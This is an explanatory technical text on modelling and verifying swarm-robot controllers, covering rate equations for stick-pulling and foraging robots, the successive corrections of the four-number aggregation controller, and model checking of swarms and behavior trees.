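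These models usually assume that robots are well mixed, so every walking robot is equally likely to meet every waiting one. The clustering robots would violate this assumption. A robot that has just left the cluster is still beside it and may stop again immediately, which makes the cluster last longer. Robots in the middle are hidden behind others and don't attract any walking robots, which makes the cluster grow more slowly. The equation doesn't show which effect is larger.

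The assumption of no long memory is easier to relax. If the robots waited for exactly 10 seconds instead of leaving at random, the equation would have to include how many stopped 10 seconds earlier. Researchers call a system semi-Markov if its next transition depends on the present state and the time spent in it. Adding more memory quickly makes the model impractical, because each yes-or-no memory variable can double the number of states.

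The numbers in a model come from several places:

| Quantity | Where an engineer finds it |
|---|---|
| States, arrows and leaving probabilities | In the controller |
| Length of a timed action | In the controller |
| Length of a maneuver, such as turning away from a robot | Tests with one or two robots |
| Real speed and detection width | Tests with one or two robots |
| Number of robots, number of objects, floor area | The plan for the mission |
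| Encounter rates in crowded or unusual places | Simulations or experiments with the group |

*A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems* (Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan) calls finding the transition rates the main challenge in studying real systems. If engineers can't calculate or measure a rate, they can fit it by choosing the value that makes the model best match a group's observed behavior. A fitted rate may not be valid for another group, though. For example, a rate fitted to data from ten robots already includes the effect of crowding among ten robots.

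### Two robots to a stick

The best-tested models of this kind describe robots that pull sticks out of the ground. In *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon used Kheperas, small wheeled robots with grippers, in the 40 cm arena with four sticks. The sticks were too long for one robot to pull out. A robot that found one lifted it halfway and held it for a set time. If another robot arrived in time, it pulled the stick out. Otherwise, the first robot let go and moved on. An experimenter put each extracted stick back in its hole.

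How long should a robot hold on? The number is in the hand-written controller, but the best value depends on how many robots and sticks there are. In the simplest model, a robot is either searching or holding a stick, and the group works fastest when half the robots are doing each. Lerman and colleagues derive the holding time that achieves this. With N robots, M sticks and the encounter rate α = 0.02 per second from above, it is:

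```
best time = 2/(g·α·N) · ln[ (2M − N) / (2M − (1 + g)·N) ]
```

The number g is 0.35, because a robot could recognize a stick that another was holding from only about 35% of all directions. With four sticks, the formula gives:

| Robots | Best holding time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 31 seconds |
| 5 | 50 seconds |
| 6 | As long as possible |

According to the formula, robots can hold on indefinitely only when there are more than 2/(1 + g) = 1.48 robots per stick. Five robots with four sticks should therefore still give up after a while, even though one robot is free to help when the other four are each holding a stick. A reader who found "hold for 50 seconds" in the controller would need to know the number of robots and sticks to tell whether that was a good choice.

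Martinoli and colleagues tested a more detailed model with six states, including avoiding obstacles and a short "success dance" after pulling out a stick. They measured speeds, detection distances and the lengths of maneuvers with one or two robots, then left these numbers alone instead of adjusting them to match the group. They compared four versions of the experiment:

- two to six real robots, with three runs of about 20 minutes per setting, limited by the batteries
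- a simulator that calculates each robot's path and sensor readings, with up to 24 robots
- a "microscopic" model, which gives each robot its own state machine and draws its encounters at random
- equations for the average number of robots in each state, with up to 600 robots

The real robots pulled out slightly fewer sticks than the simulated ones. Their grippers sometimes got tangled or dropped a stick because of a noisy sensor, which did not happen in the simulator. The microscopic model agreed closely with the simulator for two, four and six robots and ran about 25,000 times as fast. The equations did not match the simulator well for these small groups, but they matched it much better with 8, 16 and 24 robots and 16 sticks in an arena with four times the floor area.

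The researchers tested real robots only in groups too small for the equations to be accurate. The good results for larger groups come from comparisons with a simulator. The equations differed from the microscopic model again with 200 to 600 robots, so a larger group does not always make them accurate. Martinoli and colleagues suggest that averages can't fully capture how robots share a limited number of sticks, but they could not estimate the size of this error in general.

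This problem with small groups doesn't arise when the robots' moves don't depend on each other. Martinoli and colleagues also describe robots that search and, with probability p per step, spend T steps avoiding something. Of N robots, N/(1 + p·T) are searching on average, which is 44% of the group when p = 0.63 and T = 2. The equations agree exactly with the microscopic model for any number of robots. In the clustering example, by contrast, the rate at which robots stop depends on how many others are already waiting.

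### When the arena fills up

The stick-pulling models become inaccurate when there are more than about ten robots in the 40 cm arena. In the simulator, crowding increasingly interfered with the robots' work, but even the microscopic model predicted that performance would keep rising.

The reason is how the model calculates encounters. It divides the floor into non-overlapping zones in which a robot would detect the wall, a stick or another robot. From the distances in the paper, the wall and the four sticks take up about 38% of the floor and each robot about 6%, so ten robots fill the rest and the model has no room for more. Simulated robots, however, bunched together so that their zones overlapped, which left space around the sticks for others to work in. What a robot did next depended on its path and its neighbors' paths, which the model doesn't track. The 20 robots in the clustering example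 would far exceed this limit if they were Kheperas in an arena of that size.

Crowding can also change whether it makes sense to add robots. *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2002) models robots that collect objects and have to avoid each other. When the robots only had to pick objects up, larger groups collected them faster, but each robot accomplished less.

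Bringing the objects home is harder because the robots all head for the same place. In the version of this model described by Lerman and colleagues, the number of searching robots, S, falls through encounters at this rate:

```
α_r · S · (S + N)
```

The extra S is needed because when two searching robots meet, both have to stop searching. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) uses the same term for a swarm of foragers. The term fits very small groups poorly. With one robot and α_r = 0.04 per second, it equals 0.08 per second, so in the equations a lone robot interrupts its search about every 12 seconds to avoid other robots, even though there are none. This may partly make up for the time the robot spends avoiding walls, which the equations leave out.

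Lerman and colleagues compared the model with simulations in which one to ten robots collected 20 pucks. The trip home took 16 seconds without interference, and encounters were twice as frequent near home as elsewhere. The model and the simulations agreed well on the total collection time. In both, adding robots sped up the work up to a certain group size and slowed it down beyond that. According to the review by Lerman and colleagues, this best size is smaller when robots take longer to get around each other.

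But the researchers based part of the model's crowding on the simulations rather than on the behavior of one robot. Simulated robots in larger groups needed several attempts to avoid each other, so the researchers made the avoiding time in the equations grow with N. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the stick-pulling results, for which Martinoli and colleagues fixed every number beforehand.

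Sugawara and coworkers, whose work Lerman and colleagues also review, got a different result. When their foraging robots did not communicate, the time to finish was inversely proportional to the number of robots, with no best group size. Lerman and colleagues attribute the difference to the location of the home area, which would not be visible in a controller's "go home" instruction. Home was in the center of Sugawara's arena, where robots could approach from all sides, but at the edge of the other arena, where they got in each other's way.

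The simplest way to include such differences is to use separate encounter rates for robots near home and far away, as both foraging models do. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* goes further by adding each robot's position to its state. The resulting equation is too complex to be useful in its general form, but it becomes much simpler if robots' movement doesn't depend on when they change state.

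### Robots that adjust their own timers

Foraging robots can also change numbers in their own controllers while they work. *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, by Liu, Winfield and Sa, models robots that adjust how long they rest in the nest and how long they search before giving up. Food brings the swarm energy, and searching uses it. A robot rests less after finding food and more after returning with nothing. Collisions make it search less and rest more, and news of its teammates' successes and failures also changes both times.

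Each robot soon has its own resting time, which should defeat a model that only counts robots. Liu and colleagues solve this by grouping the robots that start resting at the same moment and with the same result. A group starts with the average resting time for the swarm and adjusts it according to the robots' rules. When its robots leave the nest, they change the average in proportion to their number. Suppose the average is 40 steps in a swarm of eight, and two robots set off after their resting time has dropped to 32. The new average is:

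```
40 + 2·(32 − 40)/8 = 38 steps
```

The model also merges the controller's nine states into five and adds four states for robots avoiding a collision. Liu and colleagues report that the model matched simulations with reasonable accuracy, both in the swarm's final energy and in how that energy changed over time.

In a later paper, *Modeling and optimization of adaptive foraging in swarm robotic systems*, Liu and Winfield (2010) report "very good accuracy" in predicting the swarm's performance. They then used the model in a genetic algorithm that searched for better adjustment rules. Such equations can therefore help automatic design too, since a search can try many more candidates if it doesn't have to simulate every robot. But the search could also exploit errors in the model, much as evolved neural networks exploit quirks of a simulator.

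### One rule, fifty robots

In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025), equations predicted the behavior of a larger group of physical robots. The robots, called kilobots, chose as a group between a red and a blue option, represented by colored tiles on the floor. Each robot supports one option at a time. It takes noisy measurements of that option's quality and broadcasts its opinion for longer if the measurements are high. It then listens to a randomly chosen neighbor.

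The researchers compared two rules for a robot whose neighbor disagrees with it. Under "direct-switch", the robot adopts the neighbor's opinion. Under "cross-inhibition", which resembles how honeybees choose a nest site, it becomes undecided and then adopts the next opinion it hears. Each rule is a single line in the controller, and both normally lead a swarm to agree on the better option.

The rules have very different effects when some opinions don't come from the group, for instance because robots sometimes copy the color of the tile beneath them, receive tampered messages, or receive messages from stubborn robots that never change their opinion. Zakir and colleagues show that the same mathematical term can represent all three. With such opinions present, swarms using direct-switch often got stuck without a decision, while those using cross-inhibition decided faster and agreed more widely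 under many conditions. This would be hard to foresee by comparing the two lines, because becoming undecided looks like a slower way of changing opinion.

Simple equations based only on these rules predicted the general behavior correctly but got the numbers wrong. A second set, which also included the time robots spent measuring and broadcasting, agreed closely with simulations. In 24 experiments, 50 physical kilobots also followed the predicted trends, although the swarm fell slightly short of full agreement in some cases, probably because robots got stuck at the edge of the arena. Zakir and colleagues also ran random simulations of the Markov chain, since equations for averages assume an infinitely large swarm.

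### Applying the method to evolved machines

People wrote the controllers in all of these studies. The method should also suit AutoMoDe's machines, because their diagrams show the states and probabilities. For example, one machine gathers robots on a 60 cm black patch in a 4.91-square-meter arena. An exploring e-puck driving at 12 cm per second finds the patch at a rate of about 0.12 × 0.6 / 4.91 = 0.015 per second, or once every 68 seconds.

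The machine has two states, EXPLORE and STOP, but the equations need at least three, because they must separate exploring robots on the patch from those off it. An exploring robot on gray floor takes more than a minute on average to reach the patch, whereas one already on it usually stops again within a fraction of a second. Using only the diagram's two states would give the wrong rate for the transition from EXPLORE to STOP.

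The leaving rate depends on how many neighbors a stopped robot has. All robots on the patch are within 70 cm of each other, so this count is the number of others on the patch plus roughly a third of those elsewhere. With two patches, the model would also need a separate count for each patch.

Group-level equations are a much worse fit for state machines whose states contain evolved neural networks. Martinoli and colleagues could treat "avoid obstacles" as one state with an average duration, even though a small neural network controlled it, because they only wanted to predict how many sticks the robots pulled out. They doubt that this would work for a controller made entirely of such routines. Den Toom's evolved machines also hardly ever changed state. In a swarm of such robots, nearly all N would always be in the same state, whatever they were doing, so an engineer would learn almost nothing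 from the equations.

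## A four-number controller whose group behavior was misjudged

Rate equations are of little use for a controller that has no states to count and whose effect depends entirely on the robots' positions and headings. One such controller consists of only four numbers, and researchers have been correcting each other's claims about it since 2014.

Gauci, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2014), wanted e-pucks to gather into one compact cluster using as little equipment as possible. Each robot had a single front sensor that detected whether another robot was directly ahead, at any distance. The robots had no memory and could not communicate. A controller for such a robot can only assign one pair of wheel speeds to "robot in view" and another to "no robot in view".

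The researchers tried 21 values for each of the four speeds, which gave 194,481 controllers, and simulated each one 100 times with 10 robots for three minutes. The score rewarded groups that became compact quickly. The winner, with speeds as fractions of the maximum and negative numbers for backward, was:

```
no robot in view    left wheel −0.7    right wheel −1
robot in view       left wheel  1      right wheel −1
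```

### What one robot does

With no robot in view, both wheels run backward, the right one faster, so the robot backs around a circle. The wheels go around the center of this circle in the same time, so their distances from it are in the same ratio as their speeds. They are 5.1 cm apart, which puts each one 2.55 cm from the middle of the robot. If the middle of the robot is R cm from the center of the circle:

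```
(R − 2.55) / (R + 2.55) = 0.7 / 1
R = 2.55 × 1.7 / 0.3 = 14.45 cm
```

The top speed is 12.8 cm per second, so one lap takes about 8.3 seconds. When another robot comes into view, the wheels run at full speed in opposite directions, so the robot turns clockwise on the spot.

That describes one robot completely, and anyone can work it out quickly. It is harder to see why such robots would gather, since none of them ever drives toward another. They gather because the center of each robot's circle is always 14.45 cm to its left. As the robot turns clockwise, this center moves forward, toward whatever the robot sees, so its next lap is a little closer to the other robot.

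For a robot circling near a parked one of radius r, Gauci and colleagues derived how the distance d from the center of the circle to the parked robot changes with each sighting:

```
new d² = old d² − 4·R·r = old d² − 214        (r = 3.7 cm)
```

The first sighting brings the circle only about 1 cm closer from 100 cm away, but almost 4 cm closer from 30 cm away. The circling robot can bump into the parked one once d falls to 21.85 cm. Starting from 100 cm, this takes at most 45 laps, or just over six minutes.

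The search also showed that driving straight toward a robot in view, which seems the obvious way to gather, gave worse results than turning.

### The evidence that it worked

Gauci and colleagues simulated ten group sizes from 100 to 1,000 robots, 100 times each, and every run ended with all the robots in one cluster. Groups of 1,000 took about 7.6 times as long as groups of 100. Groups of 100 still gathered when their sensors missed a quarter of the robots in front of them and reported robots that weren't there a quarter of the time.

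The researchers then ran 30 trials of 15 minutes each with 40 e-pucks in a 4 by 2.25 meter arena. All 40 robots ended up in one cluster in 27 trials, and 39 did in two others. The remaining trial ended with clusters of 25 and 15, which merged after the robots ran for about three more minutes. On average, 98.6% of the robots were in the largest cluster at the end of a trial.

Observations of the robots showed how clusters find each other. When a robot at the edge of a cluster sees no robots elsewhere, it tends to circle to another part of the edge, from which it may see another cluster. As many robots do this, the cluster creeps toward the other one. Gauci and colleagues compare the effect to convection. They said they could not analyze it rigorously, so they had no proof for groups.

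The researchers did offer a proof for two moving robots. It uses the distance between the centers of the two circles, which shrinks each time one robot sees the other. By assuming that the distance shrinks as little as possible at each step, they calculated an upper limit on the time until the centers are 36.3 cm apart. The robots can't touch at greater distances, and the researchers counted them as gathered at 36.3 cm or less.

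### Back to back

Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, set out to prove that the controller would always work for more than two robots, as the experiments suggested. Instead, they found starting positions from which it fails for any number above three. In this example with six robots, the arrows show which way each one faces:

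```
 ↑     ↑     ↑
 o     o     o
 o     o     o
 ↓     ↓     ↓
```

The robots stand in back-to-back pairs, all facing outward along parallel lines. None has another in view, so each tries to back up, but its partner pushes just as hard the other way and neither moves. The sensor readings therefore never change, and the robots stay like this forever. If the number of robots is odd, the last three stand back to back in a triangle.

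In the published arrangement, the gap between pairs is half a robot wide. By the 2014 definition, two robots belong to the same cluster if a third would not fit between them, so this row would already count as gathered. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap, because pairs a meter apart are just as stuck.

The deadlock needs a perfect balance of forces, and Daymude and colleagues report that it doesn't occur in practice with real e-pucks. A wheel slips or a collision nudges one robot sideways, and the two push past each other. They also added random pushes and sensor errors to their simulations and found that the controller tolerated small amounts of both.

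In a simplified version on a triangular grid, where nothing can slip, the robots often got stuck and needed errors to get free. They gathered fastest when about 22% of their sensor readings were wrong.

A wider field of view can make a group of robots slower. Daymude and colleagues proved that a robot with a cone-shaped field of view reaches a parked robot in fewer laps than one that sees only along a line. But in simulations of larger groups, robots with wide cones had another robot in view most of the time, so they mainly turned on the spot.

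One expert, Aaron Becker, had erred in the other direction by conjecturing that robots starting in a symmetric ring would circle each other forever without gathering. In simulations with 3, 5 and 10 robots, Daymude and colleagues found that the robots did gather, although small groups kept touching and moving apart.

### Two robots on one circle

Daymude and colleagues still accepted the proof for two robots, but Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found a gap in the proof. Suppose two robots are on opposite sides of the same circle, both driving backward around it at the same speed. Each looks out along a tangent, away from the circle, so neither ever sees the other. They circle forever, 28.9 cm apart, yet they count as gathered under the proof because the centers of their circles are 0 cm apart.

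The circles need to coincide only roughly. If the robots face in opposite directions, each one's line of sight misses the middle of the other by at least 28.9 cm minus the distance between the circles' centers. A robot's radius is only 3.7 cm, which leaves plenty of room for error. The robots also avoid touching as long as the circles' centers are less than about 21 cm apart.

The 2014 proof for a parked robot needs a similar exception, because a robot that starts out circling a parked one will never see or touch it if the parked robot is within 7 cm of the center of the circle.

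Steinberg and Solovey simulated two robots from 10,000 random starting positions, with the same average floor area per robot as in the 2014 search. In 4.24% of these runs, the robots either fell into a repeating pattern or had not gathered after 5,000 seconds. The 2014 paper also included 1,000 simulations of two robots. Those simulations could not have revealed the problem if they used the same 36.3 cm threshold for counting robots as gathered.

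One remedy is to make the circle so small that two robots can't fit on it. Changing −0.7 to −0.18 reduces the radius to 3.67 cm, and with this controller the robots gathered from all 10,000 starts. Steinberg and Solovey have no proof that it always works, but they do prove it for a different controller:

```
no robot in view    left wheel −a    right wheel a
robot in view       left wheel  b    right wheel b
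```

The robot turns on the spot until it sees another, then drives straight ahead. (The paper describes the turn as clockwise, but these speeds turn the robot counterclockwise. The proof works either way.) There are three cases:

1. If neither robot sees the other, both turn on the spot, and within one turn at least one of them sees the other.
2. If only one sees the other, it drives straight toward it while the other keeps turning in place. It either arrives or comes into the other's view.
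3. If both see each other, both drive forward. Each one's path leads into the other's body, so they keep each other in view until they touch.

The robots can only move down this list, so they always meet. Gauci and colleagues mentioned in 2014 that a controller of this kind always brings two robots together, but they did not pursue it. Their search with 10 robots favored turning rather than driving straight ahead.

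### Thirty-six kinds of controller

The new controller works with two robots because, once they meet, they face each other and keep pushing forward. The same behavior makes it fail with four robots if they meet as two separate pairs, because neither pair ever looks for the other. Steinberg and Solovey proved that for every controller of this form, there is a number of robots and a starting arrangement from which the group never gathers.

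They sort a robot's possible movements into six types: straight forward, straight backward, forward in a circle, backward in a circle, turning on the spot, and standing still. A controller has one movement for each of the two sensor readings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 categories, and a few arrangements cover them all:

| Controller | Arrangement that never gathers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for at least one reading | All robots start with that reading | 11 |
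| Drives forward, straight or in a circle, on seeing a robot | Separate pairs pushing against each other face to face | 10 |
| Backs straight up on seeing a robot | Two robots that face each other and back away forever | 5 |
| Backs around a circle on seeing a robot | A ring of robots, each backing into a neighbor, with one robot in the middle | 5 |
| Turns on the spot on seeing a robot | Usually a ring with one robot in the middle | 5 |

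The original controller is in the last row, and the back-to-back pairs already rule it out. Steinberg and Solovey also give a second counterexample for it, a ring of robots that face outward and try to back toward the center but wedge against each other like the stones of an arch. The robot in the middle always has part of the ring in view, so it turns on the spot forever.

The formulas in the paper's table of movements don't cover wheels that turn in opposite directions at different speeds, or cases where only one wheel turns. These cases make up about half of the wheel settings in the 2014 search. They also move the robot in a circle, so the same arrangements probably work, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

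The proof also assumes noise-free sensors and motors, wheels that never slip and robots that can't push each other. It shows only that each controller fails from some start, which could be extremely rare. For a family of controllers that includes the original one, Steinberg and Solovey proved that a random start in a large enough area has a probability above zero of failing, for any even number of robots from four up. Their lower bound on that probability shrinks exponentially as the number of robots grows, so the result is compatible with the 1,000 successful simulations from 2014.

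To see whether noise would break up a ring, they simulated rings of 6 to 11 robots around a central one, using the controller with the smaller circle. They shifted the robots slightly out of place, and in some tests also altered the wheel speeds or made collisions bouncier. Under every condition, the ring failed to break up in some runs, and larger rings generally failed to do so more often. Bouncier collisions made failure more common, possibly because they let the ring close more evenly.

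Steinberg and Solovey conclude that noise and more realistic physics don't help, so robots need stronger capabilities to be sure of gathering. That conclusion is too strong for real swarms, because their simulations started close to an arrangement they had designed to fail, and Daymude and colleagues found that small amounts of noise help robots escape the back-to-back deadlock. An engineer who needs a guarantee needs a different kind of robot, but for one who can accept an occasional straggler, the 30 trials with physical e-pucks are fairly reassuring.

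### Easy to read and easy to misjudge

The people who made these mistakes all knew exactly what one robot does, but they misjudged how robots affect each other's sensor readings, which the four numbers don't describe. If experts can misjudge two robots running a two-line program, an engineer who understands a four-state machine or a nine-node tree should not expect to know what 20 robots will do with it.

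Simulation and reasoning were also good at finding different failures. Two robots fail from about one in 24 random starts, so a few hundred simulated pairs would have exposed the problem, as long as the test for success was right. The back-to-back deadlock never stopped any of the 1,000 simulated groups of 100 or more robots. But a reader who notices that the robot backs up when it sees nothing, and that it has no rear sensor, has good reason to ask what happens when another robot is behind it.

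The controller's simplicity also made the corrections possible. In every arrangement in the table, each robot's reading stays constant whatever the others do. The controller therefore determines what each robot does from then on, and a person can work out the whole group's behavior on paper. With two readings and six types of movement, there are few enough cases to check by hand. No comparable list of cases exists for the 50-weight neural networks from the Brussels experiments, so nobody could rule out that whole class of controllers in the same way.

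### Mapping where a controller works

Later work on one-bit controllers examines the conditions under which a group behavior is reliable, rather than whether it always occurs. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that always drive forward, curving one way when they see another robot and the other way when they don't. This rule can produce milling, in which the robots follow each other around a circle.

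The same rule produced six kinds of group behavior in simulation, depending on settings such as the group size and the sensor's field of view. These included a stable circle, a misshapen circle, a clump of colliding robots and a split into several groups. Vega and colleagues ran ten simulations for each combination of settings and plotted how often a stable circle formed. They call these plots phase diagrams, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. In the diagram for group size and field of view, a stable circle forms only in a narrow band of combinations.

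An engineer can use such a diagram to predict the group's behavior without running new simulations, for example after a robot breaks down. Vega and colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots that recognized each other by green balls on top. Six robots formed a stable circle, as predicted. The simulations also predicted a stable circle for seven, but the real circle gradually broke apart after forming. The researchers attribute this to imperfections in the robots that their simulator doesn't capture.

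A different rule was more dependable. A robot following it backs straight up when it sees another robot and otherwise turns on the spot, which should make a group spread out evenly. The simulated robots spread out evenly at every speed and turning rate tested, and the physical robots did too in every trial.

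## Checking symbolic controllers with formal verification

Steinberg and Solovey could examine the four-number controller by hand because it has so few cases. A controller with more states soon has too many cases to check this way, but software can work through them if every line of the program has an exact meaning. For example, both a person and a computer can apply the rule "change to AVOID when P > 0.5".

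The main method is model checking. An engineer supplies a finite-state model of the robots and their surroundings, along with a property to check. The software follows every possible move from every permitted starting state until it finds no new states. It then either confirms that the property holds in all runs or prints a run that violates it, known as a counterexample.

Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not":

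```
G p      p holds now and at every later step
F p      p holds now or at some later step
G F p    p keeps becoming true again, forever
```

For each robot, the formula G F connected means that the robot eventually rejoins the group, however often it gets lost. This fails only if a robot can end up permanently disconnected, so the software searches for a loop of states in which the robot is never connected.

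### Three robots on a grid

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked this property for the alpha algorithm, a hand-written controller that should keep a swarm together by radio contact:

```
FORWARD     drive straight ahead
              → COHERENCE   with fewer than α neighbors in range:
                            turn around
COHERENCE   drive straight ahead
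              → FORWARD     with at least α neighbors in range:
                            turn left or right at random
```

The smallest model was a 5 by 5 grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. Robots move one square per step, and their radios reach the eight surrounding squares. Each robot can occupy any of 25 squares, face any of four directions and be in either of two modes, giving it 200 possible states. Two robots have 200² = 40,000 joint states, and three have 8 million.

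With α = 1 and all robots moving at the same time, the property held for two robots on every grid the researchers tried, but failed for three. In one counterexample, robots A and B start next to each other, heading north. Robot C starts beside A, heading south:

| Step | Row of B | Row of A | Row of C | C's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | South |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | South |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | North |
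| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | North |

After one step, C has lost contact. It turns around and follows A forever at the same speed, two rows behind. A and B never turn back because each still has the other as a neighbor. With only two robots, both would lose contact and turn back.

A reader could find this failure on paper in three steps, but would first have to think of this starting position, while the software tries every starting position. Neither widening the radio range to two squares nor raising α to 2 helped. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulator and matched them to a flaw that Nembrini, the algorithm's designer, had already described and fixed in a later version, the beta algorithm.

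Checks like this can't handle normal swarm sizes. Experiments with the alpha algorithm typically use 40 robots, which would have about 10⁹² joint states even on the smallest grid. The property would also be too weak for larger groups, because four robots that split into two separate pairs would satisfy it. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reduced the number of states by storing the robots' positions relative to each other, and got the same verification results.

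### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Much larger groups are possible if the model leaves out positions. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, studied foraging robots with five states: searching, grabbing food, depositing it, going home without any, and resting. Twenty such robots have 5²⁰ joint states, about 95 trillion. Counting the robots in each state, as group-level Markov chains do, leaves far fewer. For N robots with k states each, the number of combinations is:

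```
(N + k − 1)! / (N! · (k − 1)!)  =  24! / (20! · 4!)  =  10,626
```

Counting saves this much only when there are many robots and few states. For three robots running the alpha algorithm, each with 200 states, it would only reduce the 8 million joint states to about 1.35 million.

Konur and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, on swarms of 100 to 500 robots. Each swarm started with 2 million units of energy, gained 250 for each food item and used 50 per step for each searching robot. In one test, food became steadily harder to find, and they confirmed with PRISM that the swarm's energy would never fall below 1.9 million.

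They also asked for the probability that a swarm would have at least its initial energy from step 2,000 onward, and PRISM returned 0.59. That figure covers all group sizes in the range and all chances of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, so it isn't a forecast for any particular swarm. Within the model, the number of robots in each state follows average flows, rounded to whole robots, so chance seems to enter only through the choice of settings. If so, 0.59 would be the share of settings in which the swarm kept its energy, and "all possible runs" doesn't include runs of bad luck, which can end a small cluster of robots within seconds. The model also leaves out the time robots spend avoiding each other.

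People wrote both the alpha algorithm and the foraging controller, but AutoMoDe's automatically designed state machines also look like good candidates for formal verification. With four states and three floor colors, each robot can be in one of 12 combinations. A model that counts how many of 20 robots are in each combination has about 85 million states, and Konur and colleagues cite PRISM models with up to 10 billion. However, AutoMoDe's machines can also react to the number of neighbors within 70 cm, which the counts don't include. Adding the robots' positions to the model would make the number of states explode again.

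### Results for any number of robots

Verifying a property for a group of 500 robots does not prove it for 501. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) cover every group size with one finite model. For a property about a single robot, they model that robot in full and replace all the others with a list of the states that at least one of them is in. The list does not record how many robots are in each state, so when a robot leaves a state, the model allows for both the state being empty and other robots still being in it.

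This model includes every run of every real swarm, plus some runs that no real swarm could produce, so a property that holds in the model holds for all group sizes. A failure might come from one of the impossible runs, so if the property fails, the software looks for a cutoff, a group size whose result also applies to all larger groups.

For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, the cutoff was three robots, and the property failed for three. It therefore fails for every larger swarm too. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes. By comparison, a direct check of five robots involved 2.8 × 10³⁴ states, and one of seven ran out of time. (The paper gives α as 2, but it also reports that two robots pass, which is impossible if each needs two neighbors. The results fit α = 1.)

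In this case, a person can reach the same conclusion on paper. All the robots start in the same square, and the model has no collision avoidance. With any number of robots, if one goes west and all the others go east, the others stay together and the first follows two squares behind them forever. But "fails" only means that at least one run fails. If 20 robots choose among four directions at random, the chance that exactly one goes the opposite way from all the rest is about one in 14 billion. Other combinations also fail, but the verdict doesn't measure how often.

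Whether a property holds for all group sizes is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer the question for every controller and every property. Roughly speaking, a group of n robots can simulate the first n steps of any computer program. A procedure that always gave an answer for all group sizes could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The search for a cutoff may therefore never end.

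Researchers avoid this by narrowing the problem. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) defines a restricted class of systems for which a procedure can determine the cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, ask instead whether a behavior always occurs above some group size. Flocking, for example, may need a minimum number of robots. Their procedure finds such a threshold whenever one exists. In their model, the arena is finite, and a robot can detect which actions its neighbors perform but not how many perform each one.

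Small changes to a verification problem can make it undecidable. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move around a ring of unknown size. Whether something bad can ever happen is decidable if all the robots move in step, but generally undecidable if they don't. They note that handwritten proofs about such robots have often contained errors, as the proof about two gathering robots did. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) report that the problem is also undecidable for robots that act at random, and offer a procedure that works in some cases.

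### Checking one behavior tree

Model checkers can handle very large behavior trees for a single robot. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a behavior tree and its surroundings into a form that a model checker can read. The tool treats a whole tick as a single step instead of counting each visit to a node. Within a five-minute limit, this version checked a tree of 2,055 nodes, while a node-by-node version ran out of time at 519. An earlier framework by Oliver Biggar and Mohammad Zamani supports only true-or-false variables.

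The tool found an error in a published tree for a drone that should land when its battery is critical. One sequence in the tree has memory, so it skips the battery checks while a later child is running, much as the light-seeking robot's sequence skipped its obstacle check. A drone already responding to a low battery can therefore fail to detect that the battery has become critical. The tree's original formal specification did not cover the battery, so nobody had checked this behavior.

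The result of a check can also depend on how the property is worded. For a drone that moves at random, "it will always reach the goal eventually" is false because the drone might go back and forth forever, but "it can always still reach the goal" is true.

Some proofs about trees don't need a list of states. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, describe each tree by the situations in which it returns success (S), failure (F) or running (R). A fallback node with two children is running in these situations:

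```
R = R₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ R₂)
```

In the light-seeking tree, the first child fails whenever P is at most 0.5, so the robot steers toward the light in exactly those cases. This holds for every value of P, not just a finite sample.

A proof like this also holds in a swarm if it covers all possible readings, since those include any that neighbors cause. Every robot in a group of fifty will therefore spin right when P is above 0.5. But a proof that the robot eventually reaches the lamp would fail, because P might stay above 0.5 forever. Whether it does depends on how the other robots move, so an engineer would have to model them too, and would again have too many joint states to check.

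### Neural networks

Software can also verify neural networks, even ones that people can't read. Serbinowska and colleagues tested a tree in which a network steers a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid. The network has 1,000 hidden units, but its only inputs are four whole numbers, the coordinates of the drone and its goal. BehaVerify ran the network on all 10,000 input combinations, then replaced it with a table of the chosen actions.

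Neither of the two networks checked this way could ever steer the drone into an obstacle. One matched its training data perfectly and always brought the drone to its goal, unless the goal was inside an obstacle. The other matched 99.95% of the data but could leave the drone standing still forever. Similarly, a controller can have a high fidelity score and still fail.

The computation this method requires depends on the number of possible inputs, not on the size of the network. EvoStick's networks have 24 inputs, so even with ten levels per input the table would need 10²⁴ rows. A state machine whose only input is whether the floor is black would need two rows. BehaVerify can also represent a network's layers as formulas instead of a table, but the drone test did not use this option.

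Formal verification can also cover any number of robots when their controllers include neural networks. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, verified groups of any size in which each agent uses a neural network to perceive its surroundings and an ordinary program to choose its actions. They tested the method on a guarding game.

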